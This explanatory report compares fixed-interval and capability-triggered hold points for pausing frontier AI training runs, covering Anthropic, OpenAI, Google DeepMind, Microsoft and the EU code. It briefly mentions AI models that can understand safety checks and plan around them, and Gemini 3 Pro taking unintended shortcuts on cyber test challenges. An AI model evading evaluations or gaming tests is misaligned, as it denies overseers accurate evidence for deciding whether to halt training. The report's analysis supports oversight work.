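# Fixed-interval versus capability-triggered hold points in frontier AI training runs

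## What a hold point in a training run is

A hold point is a point where work must stop until a named authority releases it. In AI training, the developer pauses the run, examines the model, and resumes only with permission. The idea applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that such models can acquire dangerous capabilities unexpectedly, and that these capabilities may be hard to detect. Hold points can be placed at intervals chosen before the run starts, measured in computation, or they can take effect when the model reaches some measured level of ability.

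### Hold points in construction

The term "hold point" comes from construction and quality control. *Hold and Witness Points*, by the Australian builder Hutchies, defines it as a point where work may not proceed until a designated person authorises it, unlike a witness point, where that person may attend but work can continue whether or not they do.

Nuclear regulators gave the hold point legal force. The American quality rules for nuclear plants date from June 1970. The current text, in the US government's online collection of federal regulations (eCFR), describes mandatory inspection hold points "beyond which work shall not proceed" without the consent of a designated representative of the company applying for the licence. It also requires builders to mark those points in the project's documents. Under *Construction for Nuclear Installations* (2015), a guide from the International Atomic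 Energy Agency, a regulator may also stop a project at stages such as first concrete or the arrival of fuel on site. The agency advises regulators to choose points that allow inspection before irreversible steps, and to announce them early enough for the builder to plan around them.

In Canada, hold points are conditions of the nuclear licence. According to *Regulatory hold points*, from the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the licensee submits documents showing that it has completed the required work, CNSC staff inspect and make a recommendation, and the Commission or a designated officer decides whether to release the hold point. The licence for a new reactor at Darlington, Ontario, has three hold points, and the CNSC has released the first](#), which covered the building's foundation.

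These arrangements all have a defined place to stop, someone who can refuse permission to continue, and evidence to base that decision on. An evaluation supplies only the evidence. A company can test its model every week of a training run, write up each result and never pause, in which case its tests work like witness points. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, compares twelve company safety policies. Nine address when or how often to test, and eight contain conditions for halting development.

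A promise to halt can lack the parts of a hold point. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's pledge to pause if it found a risk it could not mitigate at 25%. The pledge was clear, but the developer had not tied it to a definite threshold or described a process for pausing.

The release of a hold point also has to be explicit. Jefferson Lab (2015), an American physics laboratory, circulated an account of two hold points that failed. In one, the responsible people held a discussion, nobody objected, and staff took that as permission to go ahead. They applied a decontamination gel, and contamination spread, disrupting operations for weeks.

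### The stages of a training run

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts. The run begins with pretraining, in which the model receives an enormous body of text and predicts each next token (a word or part of a word). After each batch of predictions, the training algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pretraining in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, and regards most other techniques as ways to harness the intelligence it produces.

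The reinforcement learning (RL) stage comes next. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This stage can be long. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the RL stage of its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 for "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps", meaning that performance keeps rising, but each equal gain requires multiplying the total amount of training by the same factor. A hold schedule that covers only pretraining would miss all the gains made during RL.

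Final tuning is usually shorter, and it shapes how the model answers users, which requests it refuses and how it presents itself. In practice, developers mix the stages and return to earlier ones.

Throughout the run, the developer saves checkpoints, each a copy of the model's weights at one moment. Checkpoints are normally used to restart training after a hardware failure. They also let testers examine the model as it was at that moment, and let training resume from the same place after a hold. A pause delays the run and leaves expensive chips idle, but it does not destroy the work already done.

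### The quantities that can place a hold

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer spends on training a model. For pretraining, a common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to calculate how the weights should change. A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only the active parameters count. The rule fits the RL stage less well because much of the computing goes into generating attempts.

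A developer can estimate compute before a run and measure it during the run. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a compute threshold as an initial way to identify frontier models, but warned that better data and algorithms also raise performance. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the AI company Magic, supports that warning. It reports matching the base model DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times fewer operations, or around half the pretraining compute of GPT-3. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which puts Magic's run near 1.5 × 10²³ and DeepSeek's near 8 × 10²⁴. A hold at 10²⁴ FLOP would have stopped DeepSeek's run but not Magic's, though the two models performed alike.

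Effective compute is an attempt to repair this. It adjusts training compute upward for better algorithms and data:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain over a reference method.

With DeepSeek's method as the reference, Magic's efficiency gain is about 50-fold, and the two runs have equal effective compute. Anthropic wrote a rule based on effective compute, with a check at every fourfold rise. Such a rule is difficult to apply because, although a chip can count operations, researchers have to estimate the efficiency gain, typically by comparing how much compute the old and new methods need to reach the same result on smaller models.

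That result is usually pretraining loss, the average error of a base model in predicting text that it did not see in training. For a text of n tokens, where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the correct token at position i,

loss L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ), and perplexity = e^L.

Loss is thus the logarithm of perplexity, and lower values of both are better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Differences that look small can separate generations of models. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main evaluation dataset and GPT-4 about 0.91. Such figures are comparable only when measured on the same text in the same way.

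Loss also doesn't capture every gain in capability. Pachocki notes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, does not reduce perplexity. A model can become much better at solving problems in the RL stage while its perplexity stays the same.

Capability tests measure abilities more directly, for instance by asking a model to find flaws in software or plan a laboratory procedure. Their scores depend on elicitation, which is the testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. A low score can therefore reflect poor elicitation rather than a weak model. Elicitation matters especially at a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining, because a model that cannot yet follow instructions may fail a test for that reason alone. Seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison address this problem.

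### Two schedules on one imaginary run

Suppose a developer plans a 90-day run, with 60 days of pretraining, 25 of RL and 5 of final tuning. Pretraining takes the 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP worked out above, and the chips run at a steady rate, so the whole run takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A fixed-interval schedule sets hold points in advance by the amount of compute used. Here they could fall at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the planned total, or about days 23, 45 and 68 of running time. Everyone knows the dates before the run starts, so testers can be ready. The last hold would fall inside the RL stage.

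A capability trigger is a measured result that starts a hold when the model reaches it. Suppose the rule requires a hold when loss on a fixed set of unseen text falls to 0.80. Engineers measure loss every day and expect it to reach 0.80 on day 50.

Now suppose the training method turns out to be twice as efficient as planned. The model reaches a loss of 0.80 on day 25, and the trigger stops the run that day. Under the fixed schedule, the developer has just passed the day-23 hold and trains for another 20 days before the next one. Holds counted in effective compute would also come earlier, if the developer had noticed the improvement and updated the multiplier. Once pretraining ends on day 60, however, loss may not reflect gains from RL, so the engineers would need a second trigger, such as a test score, for the remaining 30 days.

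A trigger also works only if somebody watches for it. In the other failure Jefferson Lab described, the people involved understood the hold point, but nobody remembered the trigger value when it mattered, and they finished the work without stopping.

### Three questions for comparing them

The test of whether a schedule catches fast capability gains is overshoot, which is how far a model has gone past a threshold by the time the next check finds it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that log-perplexity across OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026. These figures compare successive models, so they do not measure jumps inside a single run, but they show how quickly a schedule built on past rates can go out of date. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity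 As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right metric for pacing AI development but thought it much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains appear to account for a large part of the acceleration.

Another question is whether the developer can manipulate the schedule. The developer stands to lose from a pause, yet it normally runs the chips, keeps the compute records and conducts the tests. It could undercount operations or put little effort into elicitation. The model may also be a problem. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) warns that frontier AI, unlike the subjects of older inspection systems, can understand a check and plan around it.

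The last question is whether an international licence could use the schedule. Inspectors would have to confirm that a run had reached a hold point, while working under a government that might distrust them and at a company with trade secrets to protect. States would also need to agree that a given number means the same thing in every laboratory. These problems are very different for a count of operations and a test of weapons knowledge, because the test's questions may be too sensitive to share.

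### Rules in force in December 2026

There is no international licence for training runs, although researchers have proposed bodies that could issue one. Company safety policies are voluntary, and many of their thresholds govern a model's release more than its training. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR examined, a model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before deployment and suitable security during development. Only the "Critical" level requires the company to minimise the associated risks during development whether or not it plans a release.

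California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they set and assess capability thresholds. The European Union's AI Act is also binding, and developers can sign a code of practice that sets out how to meet its duties for general-purpose models. Neither the Californian law nor the European code requires developers to get a public authority's consent before continuing a training run past a set point.

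*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines how national law could introduce a hold point in stages. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier runs, later submit a risk assessment before starting, and eventually need approval for particular runs. That approval would amount to a hold point before training begins. *Who Can Say No?* proposes starting with contracts between laboratories and a supervisor while legislators write the law, but concedes that contracts will bind only laboratories willing to comply. A laboratory facing a stop could withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad, and one that did stop would be held back while its competitors kept training.

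## Anthropic's rule of a check at every fourfold rise in effective compute

Anthropic wrote the best-documented fixed-interval rule in the industry and kept it, with changes, from September 2023 to February 2026. The rule first appeared in version 1.0 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2023), a voluntary commitment to match its safety measures to the abilities of its models. Anthropic promised to test models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even if that point fell in the middle of a training run. It also promised to test them every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

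### The 2023 rule

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. It placed Claude 2, then its newest model, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example with biological weapons, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Before training an ASL-3 model, the company needed security that would probably stop criminals and terrorist groups from stealing the weights.

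Anthropic tested at intervals because serious tests take a long time and probably require some fine-tuning first on a half-trained model, so a company cannot run them continuously. Between rounds, a model can pass a threshold unnoticed. Anthropic tried to contain this risk by designing tests that a model would trigger somewhat below the level of real concern, and by limiting how much effective compute could increase before the next round. It aimed for a safety buffer of six times effective compute, deliberately larger than the fourfold interval.

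The scheduled check did not itself stop the run. Training could continue during the tests, and the company gave this as the reason for making the buffer larger than the interval. A hold took effect only if the model reached the test threshold and the security measures for the next level were not ready. Anthropic would then pause training and analyse the risk, and what happened next depended on the finding:

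- If the tests had been too cautious, staff would write new ones, and the board would have to approve the change to the policy before training continued.
- If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the company had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
- If the model had already passed the next level, staff would immediately lock down access to the weights, and senior executives would decide whether the danger justified deleting them.

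Version 1.0 therefore used a fixed schedule for testing and a capability trigger for holding. Only Anthropic could release a hold.

### Where the checks fall in a run

Suppose a company last assessed a model trained with 1 unit of effective compute and now plans a run of 16 units. Checks at every fourfold rise would fall at 4 and 16 units, and checks at every doubling would fall at 2, 4, 8 and 16. Checks after each quarter of the run's effective compute would fall at 4, 8, 12 and 16.

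| Schedule | Checks, as a share of the run | Last unchecked stretch | Largest rise between checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every fourfold rise | 25%, 100% | 75% | 4 times |
| Every twofold rise | 12.5%, 25%, 50%, 100% | 50% | 2 times |
| Every quarter of the run | 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% | 25% | 4 times, before the first check |

When checks come at every k-fold rise and the run ends on one of them, the stretch between the last two checks uses 1 − 1/k of the run's compute. With k = 4, that is three quarters. If the hypothetical 90-day run described earlier were this 16-fold run, and its efficiency stayed constant, the company would test the model around day 23 and not again until day 90.

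The argument for spacing checks by multiples of compute is that performance tends to rise by similar steps each time compute is multiplied by the same factor. Going from 4 units to 16 should therefore improve performance about as much as going from 1 to 4, which would make the long final stretch no riskier than the short first one. Checking at each quarter of the run gives the closest supervision late in the run, where each step adds proportionally least, because compute rises by factors of 4, 2, 1.5 and 1.33 between checks.

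Which schedule leaves the larger gap between checks depends on how much larger the run is than the last assessed model. If it is 100 times larger, the first quarter ends only after a 25-fold rise, whereas the fourfold rule requires checks at 4%, 16% and 64% of the run. If it is only three times larger, the fourfold rule requires no check, while a schedule based on quarters still requires three before the end. Quarters also depend on the planned length of the run, so the remaining checkpoints move if the developer extends it halfway through.

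### Overshoot and the safety buffer

The same multiple k also determines how far a model can overshoot. Suppose a check at effective compute C finds nothing, and the model reaches the test threshold at some later point T. The next check comes at kC, so

overshoot = kC / T.

In the worst case, the model reaches the threshold just after the earlier check, so T is almost equal to C and the overshoot is almost k. If T is equally likely to fall anywhere between the two checks on a logarithmic scale, a typical value is the midpoint on that scale, C√k, which gives an overshoot of √k. With fourfold spacing, the overshoot is therefore 4 in the worst case and 2 in a typical case. With twofold spacing, it is 2 and about 1.4.

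Let B be the safety buffer, so that the model becomes dangerous at B × T. The next check comes in time if kC is less than B × T. Since T can be almost as low as C, this is guaranteed only if k is less than B. Anthropic's figures, k = 4 and B = 6, satisfied this condition. After the worst possible overshoot, effective compute could still grow by a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 before the model became dangerous.

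That factor of 1.5 had to cover everything else that might improve the model before someone acted on the result, including any training that continued during testing. In the 90-day run, the model reaches 1.5 times its day-23 compute by about day 34, so testers have 11 days to finish if training continues.

Post-training uses up the same slack. The term covers whatever gets more out of a pretrained model, including reinforcement learning, better prompting and tools. In version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic informally estimated that such enhancements had been worth a further threefold rise in effective compute each year, a passage that Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024). At that rate:

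- three months of post-training gains multiply effective compute by 3^(1/4) ≈ 1.3, and 4 × 1.3 ≈ 5.3, which is inside the sixfold buffer;
- six months of gains multiply it by 3^(1/2) ≈ 1.7, and 4 × 1.7 ≈ 6.9, which is outside it.

The slack would last about four and a half months. These are worst cases, in which the compute limit and the time limit are reached together, and the threefold figure is rough. Even so, they suggest that the three-month limit was necessary. Anthropic expected to need tighter rules for more dangerous models, and mentioned a possible check at every twofold rise. With the same buffer, that would double the slack to a factor of 3.

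### Late tests and a longer clock

Version 2.0 took effect on 15 October 2024. It kept the fourfold compute interval but lengthened the time interval from three months to six. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) published the results of its first review of its own compliance. The company had completed its latest evaluations three days late, and said its teams had used the time to improve elicitation. Some tests still lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, staff had not explicitly designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case.

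The buffer was a more serious problem than the three days. Anthropic explained that its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. The reasoning behind the interval holds only if k is smaller than B, so a company that does not know B cannot tell whether an interval of four is short enough.

Version 2.0 replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling would affect the model. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which covers every version, Anthropic calls such a buffer an aspirational goal and says the science of evaluations is too immature to set its size. The company also says it lengthened the interval between tests because testing every three months had pushed teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and over improving their methods.

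The new process had two stages. Staff first made a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to be fully tested. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, counted a model as notably more capable if its effective compute, as measured by automated tests in risky domains, had risen at least fourfold, or if six months of fine-tuning and elicitation improvements had accumulated. Either condition led to a comprehensive assessment, ideally finished within about a month. The assessment rules no longer mentioned checks during training.

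If the fourfold point came on day 23 of the 90-day run and training continued during a month-long assessment, the model would have about 2.3 times as much compute by the end of the assessment. The old buffer allowed for a factor of 1.5.

Other parts of version 2.2 were stricter. If a model was just below a dangerous threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, could limit further training to less than a fourfold rise until stronger safeguards were ready. If a model needed ASL-3 security that the company did not yet have, staff would compare any model in pretraining with it and pause the run once the new model had equal effective compute. This second rule is closer to a hold point than the fourfold check, because the run had to stop at a defined point and could resume only after the company had implemented the security and found it sufficient.

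### The dispute over "routinely"

Stein-Perlman objected to the word "routinely" in Anthropic's promise to carry out the preliminary assessments. He wanted a plain commitment to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, who had worked on the update, replied that the complaint seemed contradictory because the policy already amounted to such a commitment.

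Stein-Perlman replied with an example in which "routinely" means every two months. Staff might make a preliminary assessment five and a half months after the last full one and find that six months had not yet passed. They would then not begin full testing until the next check, at seven and a half months. Another participant in the discussion under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* thought the new wording was meant to set when testing starts, because the old deadline for finishing was awkward when nobody knew how long the tests would take.

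The practical disagreement was small. Stein-Perlman considered six months acceptable for the time being and worried less about late tests than about whether outsiders could state clearly what Anthropic had committed to. Clarity matters more for a licence than for a voluntary policy, because an inspector needs a date or a number to decide whether a company has missed a hold point, and "routinely" provides neither. Stein-Perlman also expected the interval to become uncomfortable once models were closer to being dangerous and progress was faster, since a company could then release a model based on tests run months earlier on a weaker one. Testing each final model before release would avoid this, but he acknowledged that it delays products and gives companies a reason to rush the tests.

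### Who measures effective compute

The fourfold rule depends on effective compute, which only the developer can readily measure. In version 1.0, Anthropic proposed tracking it with measures such as loss on a test set. Version 2.2 based it on performance on relevant tasks. Anthropic planned to measure that performance on a weighted mix of datasets, including coding and science, but called the measurement an open research question and said it might replace the metric.

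A small error in estimating efficiency can use up the buffer. Suppose a developer doubles its training compute and believes that its new methods are twice as efficient. It calculates a fourfold rise and stops to test. If the methods are really three times as efficient, the true rise is sixfold, which uses up the whole of the original sixfold buffer. In general, if the true efficiency gain is e times the estimate, the worst-case overshoot becomes k × e. In this example, k is 4 and e is 1.5. Stein-Perlman made a related point about another part of the policy, that developers cannot observe effective compute directly and have to infer it from benchmarks, which is noisy.

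Even an honest developer's estimate of effective compute depends on which datasets it picks and how it weights them, because a method can be much more efficient for code than for biology. Efficiency gains can also be very large, such as the roughly 50-fold gain that Magic reported over DeepSeek's method. An outside inspector could count chips and hours, but would need the training code, the data and a series of smaller experiments to check the efficiency estimate. Developers who want to avoid a check could also split or under-report compute.

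Anthropic counted post-training improvements in calendar time because, as it explained in version 2.2, it did not yet have a metric for their effect. The six-month interval would therefore be the same whether reinforcement learning was adding a little capability or a great deal.

### OpenAI's twofold rule and Google DeepMind's sixfold rule

Two other developers adopted similar intervals. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for evaluations whenever effective compute rose more than twofold or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 set a looser target of evaluations at every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

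Google DeepMind's spacing has a worst-case overshoot of 6 and a typical one of about 2.4, so it needs a buffer larger than sixfold. In the 16-fold run, it would require one check at 37.5% of the compute, and the next would fall due well after the run had ended. OpenAI's spacing could work with any buffer above twofold, but it required four rounds of tests on the same run, compared with two under Anthropic's. Anthropic found even one round every three months too hurried, so OpenAI's rule would have been hard to follow with thorough tests. Under OpenAI's clause about breakthroughs, a sudden gain in efficiency could require a test before anyone had worked out its equivalent in compute, which addressed a weakness of the other two rules.

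Google DeepMind's February 2025 revision replaced the sixfold interval with regular testing against early-warning thresholds. OpenAI removed the twofold rule from its framework in April 2025 and linked its evaluations mainly to planned deployments.

### Risk Reports in place of the interval

Anthropic dropped the fourfold interval in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite built around Risk Reports. In these reports, due every three to six months, the company publishes its assessment of the dangers of its models and explains why it is continuing to develop and deploy them. The company kept this timing through version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026 and requires no check at any multiple of effective compute.

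The reports cover publicly deployed models and some that the company uses internally. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. These duties apply only to models in use, so a model that is still in training and has not been deployed does not require a report, however much compute it has used.

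A calendar schedule also works badly when progress accelerates. Version 3.4 illustrates a doubling in the speed of AI progress as effective compute growing 81-fold a year instead of 9-fold. In six months, effective compute would rise threefold at the slower rate, which is less than the old fourfold interval, and ninefold at the faster rate. Under the fourfold rule, checks would have moved from about every seven and a half months to about every four, with no change to the policy.

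Anthropic has not given a specific reason for removing the interval. The changelog describes version 3.0 only as a comprehensive rewrite, and the policy's introduction attributes the change of approach to a collective action problem in which, if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, put more weight on flaws in the old design. He argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that binding commitments are harder to get right than he had thought, and that a bad one can lead staff to satisfy its letter while neglecting its purpose.

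Karnofsky also described how the evidence about risk could be inconclusive. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because its argument that the danger was small had become too weak to rely on. More than nine months later, after a large effort that included a randomised controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. More frequent tests would not have settled the matter. Anthropic had reported a similar difficulty on its policy page two weeks before the rewrite. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out increasingly depended on subjective judgement.

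Anthropic also dropped the hold attached to the interval. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, found that the company no longer commits to pausing when it cannot put the required protections in place. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely in practice, partly because the earlier policy contained an escape clause for cases where competitors lacked equivalent safeguards. They also wrote that the old rules gave the company a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could bring expensive safeguards or a pause. The new system still relies largely on self-reporting, and in most cases the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a Risk Report is adequate. Anthropic can still choose to pause, and it has promised to delay development in some situations,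 for instance if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

### Holds set in raw compute

A regulator could avoid the dispute over efficiency by basing holds on raw training compute, which is much easier to count. But an efficient run can produce a strong model and still stay below the threshold, as the comparison of Magic with DeepSeek showed.

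Under California's Senate Bill 53, a model counts as a frontier model if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations. A training run of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would never reach a hold set at that figure, even if better methods made the resulting model one of the most capable in the world. A hold set at a multiple of raw compute could fail in the same way. If the last assessed model had used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fourfold rule would place the next hold at 2 × 10²⁶, and the same run would finish without reaching it.

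Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP would catch such a run, but it would also stop less efficient developers whose models are much weaker, and the threshold would have to fall again as methods improved. Setting holds at fractions of a run reduces this problem, because an inspector can find the quarter point of an 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP run, at 2 × 10²⁵, without estimating efficiency. The regulator would still have to decide which runs need a licence, and if it used raw compute, a threshold of 10²⁶ would exempt this run from every hold.

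## Early-warning tests as triggers at Google DeepMind, at Microsoft and in the EU code

An early-warning test measures an ability that a model is expected to gain before it becomes dangerous, so that a high score gives the developer time to prepare. Google DeepMind has relied on such tests since it dropped its sixfold compute interval in February 2025. Microsoft uses general benchmarks for the same purpose, and the European Union's code of practice tells developers to choose "trigger points" at which they will test.

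### From a danger to an alert score

The developer first names a dangerous capability by working back from the harm it could cause. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company did this for cyber attacks. Google studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years. Specialists estimated what each phase had cost the attackers, and Google estimated how much of that work AI could take over. It set the danger level at a model that helps attackers enough to cause severe additional harm.

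Nobody can test that directly, so the developer chooses a simpler test that a model should pass earlier. Google uses separate tasks, such as writing code that exploits a known software flaw. A real attack combines many such tasks, so a model that fails at them individually should also fail at the attack. Passing them doesn't show that the model could carry out an attack, so a high score is only a reason to investigate further. A low score is reassuring if the testers brought out the model's full ability.

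A developer then has to set an alert score low enough to leave time for a response, but not so low that every new model triggers it. Few companies commit to a number. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the twelve developers it compared.

Finally, the developer decides what it must do after an alert. It could require a second test, stronger security or a halt in training, but the alert is a hold point only if training must halt. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most companies used vague phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and that it was unclear who would make the final decision.

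### Google's alert thresholds

Google's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, dates from April. Google built it around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), at which a model without extra protections could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. They cover weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels for significant but less than severe harm. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses that model's weapons-related abilities against both kinds of level.

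An alert threshold sits slightly below a critical capability level (CCL) and is meant to "flag when a CCL may be reached before" the next full assessment. Google can base an alert on expert judgement as well as on test scores.

Google carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. For later versions, it runs a lighter check at the end of a post-training run, based on factors such as the model's size and its results on general benchmarks. It repeats the full assessment only if the model has improved enough to undermine the earlier case that its risks were acceptable. Google also assesses various checkpoints during development "as appropriate", but the framework doesn't set a date or amount of compute at which to test a model during pretraining.

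After an alert, staff estimate how close the model is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, which usually consists mainly of protections. If the risks are still acceptable and the model is far from the critical level, the plan "may include updating the alert threshold". This is sensible when the original alert was too sensitive, but the company makes the change itself, and it has the most to lose from an alert.

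Neither an alert nor reaching a critical level stops training by itself. For capabilities that outsiders could misuse, Google requires safeguards such as monitoring and refusal training "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". For automated AI research, it also requires safeguards for high-risk uses inside the company, but not for further development. Only the security requirement could hold up a run. Google must either protect the weights to a recommended level or judge its existing protection adequate, for instance because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the new version an improvement but concludes that it "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability".

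### What happened when Gemini 3 Pro set off an alert

Google's cyber test had 50 challenges, 12 of them hard. Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of the hard ones, and in November 2025 Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11. In two cases the model found an unintended shortcut. Experts read the records, decided that it could probably have solved both challenges without a shortcut, and counted them as solved.

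The score put Gemini 3 Pro above the alert threshold, which Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had also reached. Google then tested the model on 13 harder challenges that simulate whole attacks, in which it has to gather information, break in, map the network and break in again. It completed none of them. Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, released it, and kept its cyber safeguards in place.

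The easier test worked as intended, since it prompted a harder one. But a model that scores 11 out of 12 has almost no room to show further improvement, so the next useful warning would have to come from the harder set. Google had commissioned that set because it expected the old one to become inadequate.

The number of attempts matters as well. Google gave its models between 10 and 200 tries at each challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty, and counted a challenge as solved if one try succeeded. For a model with a 1% chance of success on each independent try, the chance of solving the challenge is

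- 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10% with 10 tries;
- 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87% with 200 tries.

Allowing many tries is reasonable because an attacker can also try again. But an alert score means little unless the rule fixes the number of tries.

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached Google's alert threshold for weapons of mass destruction, and Google at first could not rule out that the model was at the critical level. Later analysis convinced the company that it was not. Google then revised its framework to give more weight to real-world harm, and Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold under the revised version. Yet Gemini 3 Pro had done notably better than Deep Think on a test of DNA cloning and showed no significant change on a test of virology troubleshooting. It may have stayed below the threshold because Google changed the criteria. The new criteria may well be better, and Google kept its safeguards as a precaution,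 but an inspector comparing the two results would have to know that they were judged by different criteria.

### Microsoft's leading indicators

Microsoft screens its models with general benchmarks before it tests for specific dangers. The leading indicator assessment in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers six broad abilities, including scientific reasoning, software engineering, and planning and tool use. Microsoft treats these as precursors of dangerous capabilities. It uses only benchmarks that have enough questions to allow for randomness in the answers and on which the best models typically score below 70%, which leaves room to see improvement.

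Microsoft runs the assessment during and at the end of pretraining, after post-training and before deployment, and repeats it at least every six months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. The schedule is fixed, but mostly by stage of development rather than by date. Microsoft does not specify how many assessments it will run during pretraining, so a single early one would satisfy the wording.

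A model that shows frontier capabilities goes on to a deeper assessment. Testers fine-tune the model, connect it to tools and try to match the resources of a plausible attacker. They then grade each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical. A high or critical grade requires further review and protections before deployment.

The framework has changed since the first version, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025).

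| | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models screened | Those expected to have frontier capabilities, and any pretrained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Those covered by frontier AI laws such as the EU's, California's and New York's, and substantially fine-tuned models |
| Stages | During pretraining, after it, and before deployment | The same, plus after post-training |
| Reason for deeper tests | "A significant jump" beyond the frontier in one ability, or results beyond the frontier in most of them | "Frontier capabilities", without the earlier definition |
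| Repeat of deeper tests | At least every six months | After a material change in the deployed model's risk profile |

The new check after post-training is useful because reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability at that stage. The missing definition is a loss, although the old one had a weakness. It measured a jump against the best existing models, so a company that had been behind could improve greatly and catch up with its rivals without meeting the definition.

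Under Microsoft's framework, screening "allows for pause, review, and the application of mitigations as appropriate", which permits a pause without requiring one. Elsewhere in the framework, Microsoft makes a firmer promise that if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, "we will pause development and deployment" until better protections exist, which would stop training. But this promise applies only after Microsoft has judged its protections insufficient, which may be long after the first worrying score. The framework also does not name anyone who must approve a restart.

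### Trigger points in the EU code

The code's rules on testing during training are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed the rules would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the compute threshold might soon no longer distinguish the most advanced models, and suggested that the Commission explore capability-based thresholds.

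Companies that sign the code promise to run "lighter-touch model evaluations" at "appropriate trigger points" throughout a model's life. They can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the computing power available when the model is in use, or the tools and permissions the model has. Each company chooses its own points and justifies them in its safety framework. One company could comply by testing at every fourfold rise in compute, another by testing every month, and a third by testing at the end of each stage.

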